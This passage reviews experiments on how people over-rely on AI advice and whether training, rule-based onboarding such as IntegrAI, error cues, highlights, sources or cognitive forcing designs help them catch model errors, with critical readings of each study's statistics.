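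A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid too readily, affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. Training greatly reduced one kind of error, but some trained students still made it, and the other kind was as common as before.

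### Training for consultants and doctors

Lessons on how to use AI well may have the opposite effect. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, in a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

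| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time, in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |

The consultants who had received training did worst. The gap between the two groups that used GPT-4 could be due to chance. With about 120 people in each group, a gap that large would appear about one time in twelve if the training had no effect. But the trained group also finished sooner, which suggests they may have relied on the model more.

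The other half of the consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, which GPT-4 was good at. The training helped a little on this task. Graders rated the quality of the trained group's work at 5.86 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.68 for the group that had GPT-4 alone and 4.38 for the group without AI. So the training may have made consultants rely more on GPT-4 in both kinds of task, which helped them on this one but hurt them on the other. Since no consultant worked on both, the experiment can't show whether anyone became better at telling the two apart. The training taught effective use rather than errors, so its result isn't evidence against teaching failure-mode analysis, though it does suggest that a course in prompting can't replace such teaching.

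People can also over-rely on AI after much longer training. Akhtar et al. (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial for doctors who had first completed a programme on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results for 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The advice was free of errors for half the doctors, but for the rest the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

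Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

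Some of that gap comes from lacking correct advice rather than from overreliance. A doctor who sees that the advice is wrong and ignores it has to diagnose the patient unaided, and may well score lower than a colleague who was given correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from doctors being misled.

Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that doctors can do worse with flawed advice even after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation. It can't show whether the training helped, because it didn't test untrained doctors, who might have lost 14 points or 30.

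### What learners practised and what researchers measured

The trials are hard to combine, because they differ both in what people did during the lesson and in what the researchers counted afterwards.

| Trial | What learners did | Main measure | Which groups it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Read about errors for about four minutes | Right and wrong answers accepted | Text about errors or a general text |
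| Clerc and colleagues | Discussed faults and practised prompting for two hours | Prompts accepted, follow-up questions, final scores | Workshop or nothing |
| Bahner and colleagues | Experienced missed alarms during training | Faults overlooked, false diagnoses followed | Warning with experience or warning alone |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | Studied advice on effective use | Correct recommendations, quality of work | Training or none, both with GPT-4 |
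| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Took a 20-hour course | Diagnostic reasoning | Flawed or error-free advice, all trained |

Only Puppart and Aru counted both overreliance and underreliance on a language model's output, and their trial is one of the smallest. If they had measured only overreliance, their result would have looked like a small, uncertain improvement. Counting both might make the French workshop look better or worse. Asking more follow-up questions is useful after a poor answer but takes time after a good one, and Clerc and colleagues report follow-up questions only for incomplete prompts.

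People seemed to change most in what they had practised. French pupils who had practised continuing a conversation did so more often, and trainees whose practice had included missed alarms watched for them. The Estonian students had practised nothing, and their only clear change was that they rejected more right answers. The studies are too few and too different to establish this pattern, but it is worth testing. If it holds, practice in diagnosing errors should help students diagnose errors that somebody has pointed out to them, but teachers who also want students to notice errors would have to make noticing part of the exercise.

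Larger trials of short lessons are feasible. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, ran a randomised trial of two brief lessons, an animation and a set of images, about asking ChatGPT health questions. They analysed results from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Their main measure was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT questions in lower-risk and higher-risk situations. Changing those intentions is a sensible aim for health education, but someone who decides to ask ChatGPT less often may still believe whatever it answers.

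A trial of the same size could test reliance by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers after the lesson. One group could read about errors, another diagnose them, and a third read a general introduction to the model. With about 200 people in each group, and as much variation between people as in Estonia, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 8 points in overreliance.

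## Experiments that teach people where a particular model fails

The Estonian text and the French workshop were about language models in general, but a lesson can also be about a single model. Researchers measure which tasks that model gets wrong, then teach people the results as rules, such as "don't use this model for questions about global statistics". These rules ought to work better than a general warning because they are based on measurements of the model people are about to use.

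### Learners who wrote their own rules

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, ran an early experiment of this kind with online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, workers could give their own answer or let an AI answer for them. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as musicians and films, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

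Fifty workers went through nine practice questions, each on a different topic. After answering, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of similar questions. They then wrote a rule for when to rely on the AI. This exercise is fairly close to failure-mode analysis, because the workers had to work out the pattern themselves.

Only 25 of the 50 workers found the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. On a test of 15 new questions, scored out of 100 by how well the words of each answer matched the correct one, workers with the right rules averaged 62.8 and the others averaged 53.5. Careful people may both write better rules and read passages more closely, so the rules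 may not explain the whole gap.

Together, the 50 workers who had lessons scored 58.2, and a group without lessons scored 57.6. But only the group without lessons could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the comparison may hide a benefit of the lessons. Workers with the right rules often didn't follow them, even though the rules stayed on the screen during the test.

This is discouraging for failure-mode analysis, because half the learners missed the pattern and real errors are much messier than these. But the workers had about 20 minutes and one practice question per topic, while students on a course have weeks and a teacher who can correct any bad rules they form.

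### How IntegrAI finds and describes failure patterns

The obvious remedy was to stop relying on learners to find the rules. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a method called IntegrAI in which software finds the rules and a language model puts them into words. Their main experiment was about spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The AI in it was an image-recognition model, which drew a box around any traffic light it detected. The method has five steps:

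1. People do the task alone and then with the AI, without any lessons. The researchers record their answers and how often they adopt the AI's answer.
2. Software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar photographs get similar numbers. It then searches for regions, or groups of similar photographs, in which people would do better if they changed their habits.
3. A language model reads captions of 15 photographs from inside a region and 5 from outside it, and describes what sets the region apart.
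4. The software looks for counterexamples, namely the outside photograph that fits the description best and the inside one that fits it worst. The language model gets both and writes a new description. This step can run several times.
5. The researchers teach people the regions, one lesson for each.

For the second step, the software calculates what people would gain by following a rule in a region:

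gain = errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose a region contains 100 photographs of empty highways at night. People get 70 right with their present habits, and the AI gets 85 right. The rule "use the AI here" would cut the errors from 30 to 15. If people already used the AI for nearly all of these photographs, the rule would prevent almost no errors, and the software would search for another region. IntegrAI therefore looks for regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little, rather than simply listing the AI's weaknesses.

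The counterexamples make the descriptions more precise. In one case, the region consisted of highways at night with no cars. The first description didn't mention the absence of cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. One counterexample was a busy city street at night, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

In each lesson, learners first classify a photograph from the region, and may use the AI's answer. They find out whether they were right and whether the AI was. Then they see the general rule, which consists of the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and a gallery of other photographs from it. At the end, they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

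Learners thus receive the diagnosis without having to work out what kind of task the AI is bad at, or why, which is the main work in a failure-mode exercise. The experiment tests whether people benefit from knowing the AI's failure patterns, assuming such patterns exist, but it can't show whether diagnosing errors is a good way to learn them.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues collected the initial data for the traffic-light experiment from 25 people and 400 photographs, and used statistical models to predict what people would have done with the rest. They then tested several groups of 50 people on 20 photographs each. In a second experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions often used to test language models. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, helped them by giving an answer and a one-sentence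 explanation. The table shows the share of correct final answers.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% | not tested |
| People with AI, after IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, no lessons, advice shown with each item | 81.4% | 69.8% |
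| People with AI, after IntegrAI lessons, advice shown with each item | 79.9% | 73.7% |

With traffic lights, people who had taken the lessons did 5.4 percentage points better than people who had not (p = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also used the AI's answer for more of the photographs (25.5% compared with 16.5%). So the lessons did not make people warier of the AI overall, although the Estonian text may have. The IntegrAI lessons also covered regions where people should use the AI, which the Estonian text's section on errors did not.

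It is less clear that the rules helped. The group that only practised with feedback, on photographs chosen by a different method, scored 80.4%. Because this group did not do significantly better than people without lessons, Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the benefit of IntegrAI wasn't just familiarity with the task. But the relevant comparison is between the two groups that practised, which differ by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval about −1.5 to 6), so the rules may have added nothing to the practice. People may simply have become better at seeing traffic lights in blurred photographs, which is a form of subject knowledge.

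The rules make this more plausible. One of the ten regions had the description "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph of a road. Seven of the ten descriptions mention traffic lights, although the learner can't tell whether there is one in the photograph. IntegrAI also did poorly on road photographs in a test where the researchers had created the regions themselves and so knew the right answer. The regions it found scored 0.02, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.17 on exam questions.

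In the exam experiment, the lessons made no measurable difference. People who took them scored 0.6 points lower than people who did not, with a confidence interval from about −5 to 4 points, and used GPT-3.5's answer about as often (40.6% compared with 40.0%). Showing people the advice with each question seemed to do harm, but the difference was not significant after correction (p = .101).

Mozannar and colleagues give two possible reasons why the lessons didn't help. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included statements that it couldn't answer the question, so people without lessons already had a useful warning. GPT-3.5 was also 20 points more accurate than people working alone. Ignoring its answer in a weak subject helps only if the person does better in that subject, and few people know more than a weak model about all of anatomy, marketing and moral philosophy.

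### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed with a language model. The model's errors may have had no pattern worth teaching, or the software may have described the patterns badly. People may also have learned the patterns, but the share of correct final answers may have been the wrong way to measure what they had learned.

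To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two numbers:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern / right answers within the pattern

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 50 wrong. A pattern, such as "asks for a date", fits 30 of the questions, and the model gets 15 of these wrong and 15 right. The pattern's coverage is 15/50, or 0.30, and its error ratio is 15/15, or 1.0.

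The two numbers measure the trade-off between narrow and broad patterns. "Asks for the date of a treaty signed in Utrecht" might have a very high error ratio but cover only one error, while "requires complex reasoning" might cover nearly all the errors but also most of the right answers.

Stringham and colleagues count a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means that the model gets at least one in three such questions wrong. They stress that the right threshold depends on the use, and that a much lower one may suit medicine. The earlier rule for when to reject a whole group of answers that one can't check becomes simpler in these terms:

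error ratio > cost of rejecting a right answer / cost of accepting a wrong one

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore correct for someone who considers a wrong answer twice as bad as a lost right one.

A group's error ratio should also be compared with the model's overall ratio. In the example, the model gets 50 questions wrong and 150 right, a ratio of 0.33, so a ratio of 1.0 is unusually high. If the model got half of all questions wrong, every group could pass the threshold even if none was worse than the rest.

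### Which patterns existed

Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns by grouping questions under labels that people had already given them. For MMLU, the labels were exam subjects within mathematics and health. For MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, they were 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable.

| Questions | Model | Groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 | Share of all errors covered |
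|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 5 (every subject) | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

Stringham and colleagues conclude that teachable patterns exist, so their absence can't explain why the earlier lessons failed. The MMLU mathematics result is weak evidence of such patterns, because GPT-3.5 was bad at every mathematical subject and the only lesson to draw is not to use it for mathematics. The health questions and the school problems are better evidence, because the errors on them were concentrated in some groups.

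The two MathCAMPS rows show how quickly such patterns can shrink. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had only one group above the threshold, and avoiding it completely would spare a student only about one error in nine. The researchers excluded one standard on which accuracy was 0% because its extreme ratio would have distorted the results. Students would most want to know about that standard, unless the zero came from faulty marking. Both models are old by late 2026. Today's strongest models make far fewer mistakes on school problems, so lessons based on a topic's error ratio would need either harder tasks or a lower threshold.

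Error patterns can also be grouped by what went wrong in the answer rather than by topic. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) classified the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets this way. Recurring types included leaving out required details and misreading the question. Students who learn these patterns know what to look for in an answer, though not which questions to keep away from the model. This is closer to what students learn from a flawed database design.

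### How well software recovered the patterns

Next, Stringham and colleagues tested whether software could find the known patterns without seeing the labels. The simplest method, Direct, gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and prompted it to describe what they had in common. D5 also gave GPT-4o questions the model had got right. IntegrAI and Mapper Graphs first grouped similar questions, then had a language model describe each group.

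Another model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings of the Direct method's descriptions agreed closely with a person's. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for seven combinations of model and question set (six for Mapper Graphs).

| Method | Average match, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Direct | 3.6 |
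| Mapper Graphs | 3.2 |
| D5 | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | 2.9 |

Descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often omitted something important. For errors in abstract algebra, for instance, Direct's description mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups, and scored 4. IntegrAI's was about complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, and scored 3. A student could apply Direct's description to a new question but would struggle to apply IntegrAI's.

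The ratings measure only whether a method found the known patterns. They don't penalise false ones, which could do real harm in a lesson. The test may also be a little unfair to IntegrAI, which normally looks for places where people's habits are wrong rather than where the model is, so the researchers had to run it in a special mode.

Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may explain why the lessons about GPT-3.5 didn't help. This fits the ratings but not the earlier experiments. People improved with the traffic-light descriptions, even though these were extremely vague. They didn't improve with the exam descriptions, most of which were clear (e.g. "questions related to psychology and neuroscience") because IntegrAI had access to the subject names in that experiment. So bad descriptions do make it harder to teach people about new failure patterns, but they are probably not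 the main reason the GPT-3.5 lessons didn't help.

### Whether people learned to anticipate errors

People might still have learned the patterns without getting more answers right. To test this, Stringham and colleagues reused exam questions and descriptions from the earlier experiment, but measured whether people could anticipate the AI's errors. Twenty people saw 20 questions and, without having to answer them, said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then took lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same 20 questions again.

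Of the 20 people, 18 did better the second time. The average gain was 0.88 times the standard deviation of the gains (p = .0009), which is a large effect. The results for individual subjects were much more mixed.

| Subject | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
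| Statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions that fit no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The drop for moral scenarios seems to come from people applying a rule too widely. The lessons taught people that the AI did well on sociology questions, and they may have decided that moral scenarios were similar. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and only 3 times afterwards. Overgeneralising a rule about the AI's strengths makes learners overconfident in it, whereas most teachers worry about the opposite. Such rules therefore need limits as much as rules about weaknesses do.

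The study has no comparison group, and people saw the same questions twice. But repetition alone is unlikely to explain a change from 0.13 to 0.87 on global facts, or why the changes in both directions match what the lessons said. People clearly learned the rules and applied them, at least for an hour.

The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the overall figure. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the descriptions, and the expected response to them was "uncertain". People scored zero on these questions before the lessons, when they had no descriptions to compare them with and could hardly have known the expected response. Afterwards they scored 0.63, which adds about 0.16 to their average accuracy on the whole test. That average rose by 0.11 for people with graduate training in computer science and by 0.20 for everyone else, so these five questions account for at least three-quarters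 of the gain. On the other 15, the improvements and losses nearly cancelled out.

The test may also have measured memory and matching more than prediction. According to a caption in the study, people scored points for choosing the options that were correct "based on the onboarding", meaning the lessons. GPT-3.5 gets some questions right even in its weak subjects, but someone who repeated the rule would apparently score full marks whether or not GPT-3.5 would have failed on the question in front of them.

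The participants were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues first tried Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, but in a pilot with six people, many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two in six to have understood it. They then recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends. These participants probably tried harder than strangers would have, and may have wanted the study to succeed. However, those without graduate training in computer science gained more, which suggests that the lessons don't depend on technical knowledge.

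The failed pilot may also be relevant to the earlier experiments, since Mozannar and colleagues recruited from Prolific too. If many of their participants paid little attention to the exam lessons, the lessons had little chance to work. But they recruited people for the traffic-light experiment the same way, and those people improved, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

### Error anticipation or team accuracy

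Stringham and colleagues argue that error anticipation is a better test of a lesson than team accuracy, because team accuracy also depends on how well people do the task without the AI, as it did for Learner A. In the 200-question example, someone who accepts every AI answer gets 150 right. Someone who has learned the pattern and answers those 30 questions alone gets 135 of the other 170 right, plus however many of the 30 they answer correctly.

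| Person's own accuracy on the 30 questions | Right answers without the lesson | Right answers after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 144 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 |
| 80% | 150 | 159 |

All three people have learned the same thing about the model. People in the exam experiment were right about half the time without help, so they could have learned a good deal from a lesson without their results changing. An experiment also gives people fewer options than they have in real life. A nurse who realises that a chatbot is weak on drug doses can ask a pharmacist instead of guessing. In a study with no pharmacist, the benefit of that realisation wouldn't show up in team accuracy.

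People would have less need to anticipate a model's errors if the model could predict them itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most models' estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and newer models' estimates may be more accurate, but students can't yet rely on a model to predict its own errors.

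The case for team accuracy is that it measures results, while error anticipation measures what people say they would do. People don't always do what they say, and some workers in the 2021 experiment wrote the right rules and then didn't follow them. Mozannar and colleagues also warned in that study that proxy tasks, which stand in for the real one, can mislead researchers who evaluate AI systems. It is easy to say "I would not use the AI here" in an experiment, but much harder to act on it at two in the morning with an assignment due.

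Being able to anticipate errors isn't always useful, either. The person in the top row of the table knows exactly where the model is weak, but gets six fewer answers right by acting on that knowledge. A lesson that taught people like this to anticipate errors better would look successful but leave them worse off, unless it also taught them to compare the model's weakness with their own.

The more serious limitation for failure-mode analysis is that people anticipate errors before they see any output, so the measure doesn't test whether they can tell the 15 right dates from the 15 wrong ones. Error anticipation is a good measure of whether people have learned something about the model, and it can reveal misunderstandings that team accuracy would hide, such as the one about moral scenarios. But it can't replace a count of how many right and wrong outputs people accept.

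The exam experiment may already contain the data for such a count. Mozannar and colleagues had GPT-3.5's answer to every question and recorded when people adopted it, but they published only the overall rate. Splitting these records by subject, and by whether GPT-3.5 was right, would help show whether people learned to use its answers less in its weak subjects and more in its strong ones.

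## Experiments with warnings and error cues shown during use

People who take a lesson on a model's weaknesses have to remember it later and notice when it applies. An interface could spare them both steps by showing an error cue, a sign next to the output that it may be wrong. The cue might be a note about the kind of task, a coloured highlight or a general warning. Cues don't always help, though. When Mozannar and colleagues showed their advice next to each item without giving lessons, accuracy seemed to rise on the traffic-light task and fall on exam questions.

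### Notes about where the AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had 225 online workers each label 30 hotel reviews (real or fake), satellite images or birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the AI's answers plus notes on the kinds of item it was bad at, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its errors. It was right on 19 of the 20 items without a note, but on only 3 of the 10 with one.

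People who had the AI and the notes did better than people working alone in two of the three tasks. The gain was about 14 percentage points for reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and about 8 points for birds (0 to 16). The difference was not significant for satellite images, which people working alone already labelled with about 90% accuracy.

However, people with notes were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw the AI's answers without notes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, says the notes improved reliance in all three tasks, which is more than these results support.

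The notes helped most clearly when people had to tell apart two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes, while those who also saw notes did about as well as people working alone. With reviews, the notes made no significant difference on the items they covered, but people seemed to rely more on the AI where no note appeared. On the 20 reviews without notes, the AI alone raised accuracy by about 14 points and the AI with notes by about 21, although Cabrera and colleagues do not report the difference as significant. They suggest that an AI looks more reliable when its errors are confined to a few known groups.

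In this experiment, a missing note suggested that the AI was right, because 7 of its 8 errors were on items with notes. Real failure patterns rarely cover such a large share of errors. Those that Stringham and colleagues found in school mathematics covered little more than a third of GPT-3.5's errors. If notes covered so few errors, relying more on the AI for items without notes could do harm.

The review task also shows that notes can be hard to act on. There were only two possible answers, so someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a note appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of 30 right (87%). People with notes averaged about 70%, below the AI's own 73%. They may not have believed the notes, or may not have realised that if an AI is right only 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time.

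Cabrera and colleagues falsely told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate. They argue that this shouldn't affect the comparison because both groups received the same figure. But only one group also received notes that partly corrected it, so some of the notes' benefit may have come from that correction. The notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI.

### Highlighting possible errors

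MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlights in generated text during realistic work. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that business researchers at Accenture had 70 hours to write two company summaries, starting from text by ChatGPT. The study had 140 participants, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* by Accenture's Chakraborty (2024). One group saw plain text. A second saw possible errors highlighted in orange and a list in blue of requested information that ChatGPT had left out. A third saw the same cues, plus purple highlights on text that matched the request and reliable sources.

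| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlights also missed more errors than the others, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. These figures are relative, so if the others missed 30 of every 100 errors, people without highlights would have missed about 39 in the first summary and 33 in the second. The gain for omissions is larger, and more relevant to database designs that leave out a requirement.

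The tool was hypothetical. The researchers placed the highlights using a mixture of algorithms and human judgment, so the experiment shows how people respond to fairly good highlights, not whether software can produce them. They also left some planted errors unhighlighted, but the article gives no separate figure for how many of those errors people caught. Such a figure would show whether people assume unmarked text is safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that users may reasonably make this assumption. It adds that methods based on consistency are weakest on confident errors, which a model repeats every time.

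*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested highlights that software can produce today. The study marked words in GPT-4o's advice in light red if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in darker red if it was below about 37%. These highlights take little computation, but they measure the model's uncertainty about its wording, not about whether the statement is true. For example, a correct word may be highlighted because a synonym was also likely, while a false date goes unmarked because the model gave it a high probability.

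The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars. They answered alone, saw GPT-4o's advice, then answered again. On the logic questions, highlights made people less likely to follow wrong advice. They also seemed to make people less likely to follow correct advice, though that change was not significant. When people estimated the jars' contents, highlights made them less willing to adopt good advice in full.

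### Warnings on every answer

A general warning is the easiest cue to add because it doesn't require knowing where the errors are. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they cite, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

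Bo and colleagues found a more favourable result with a reminder to verify the information, which appeared in the same form under every piece of advice. On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice alone. It was the only cue in the experiment that significantly improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only on this task.

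The measure was a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

This ratio can rise just because people become more cautious. Someone who follows 84% of good advice and 50% of bad advice has a ratio of 1.7 and a d′ of 1. If the same person becomes more cautious and follows 50% of good advice and 16% of bad advice, the ratio rises to 3.1 but d′ is still 1. Caution alone can't explain the result for the reminder, since people also followed more of the good advice. But that result is based on two questions and was one of many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

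Even with help, people in the experiment were far from making the best use of GPT-4o's advice. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

### Sources and contradictions

Some cues are part of the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people received eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The d′ values below are calculated from the averages.

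| Answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. It was negative here because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible. Sources helped people judge both right and wrong answers, but even with sources, people could barely tell them apart.

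One reason is that 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When the model's answer was wrong, people got the question right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. People chose whether to open sources, so part of that gap may be because more careful people opened them more often. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's links.

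The best format depends on how often the model is right. When half the answers were wrong, people made slightly more good decisions with sources alone than with both. If 80% of Theta's answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have made about 65 good decisions in 100 with sources alone and 69 with both.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). They accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive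 effect.

Spotting contradictions looks promising to teach, because checking whether an answer fits its own figures takes little knowledge of the subject. About 70% of people missed or ignored the contradiction, much as many Estonian students accepted a weight of −200 grams. But the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may explain the effect. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the researchers could not measure how often people would reject a right answer because of an error in its reasoning.

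Contradictions may also be rarer in ordinary use. The researchers got the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why a false answer was correct, which made it justify an answer that the facts it gave might contradict. When a model also has the facts wrong, its explanation can be entirely consistent.

Showing people evidence seems to help them check AI answers better than showing them another AI opinion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages a search tool had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document and did about as well. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and became less accurate.

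### Making people think first

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to make people think before they accept an answer, without giving them information about errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time.

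In one design, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
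| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's ingredient chosen, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI in choosing ingredients, but people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with the forcing designs. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a small loss on the many good suggestions offset most of the gain on the few bad ones.

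The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over a simple delay. People found the forcing designs more complex. The benefit to the complete answer, including the replacement, was clear only among people who enjoy mentally demanding work.

Most experiments on reliance also have people decide first. If this makes people more careful, those experiments may underestimate how often people accept wrong output in ordinary use.

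Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on longer output. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. A second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

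Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most. But the group that saw those questions differed significantly only from the group that saw what-if questions, not from the control group. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging correctly than the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). Compared with the raw percentages, that analysis reverses the order of all four groups and also reverses which drafts were easier to judge, with flawed drafts coming out easier than sound ones. An accidental swap of right and wrong judgments in the analysis would explain both reversals. Until someone checks for that error, the experiment is weak evidence about whether questions about assumptions reduce overreliance.

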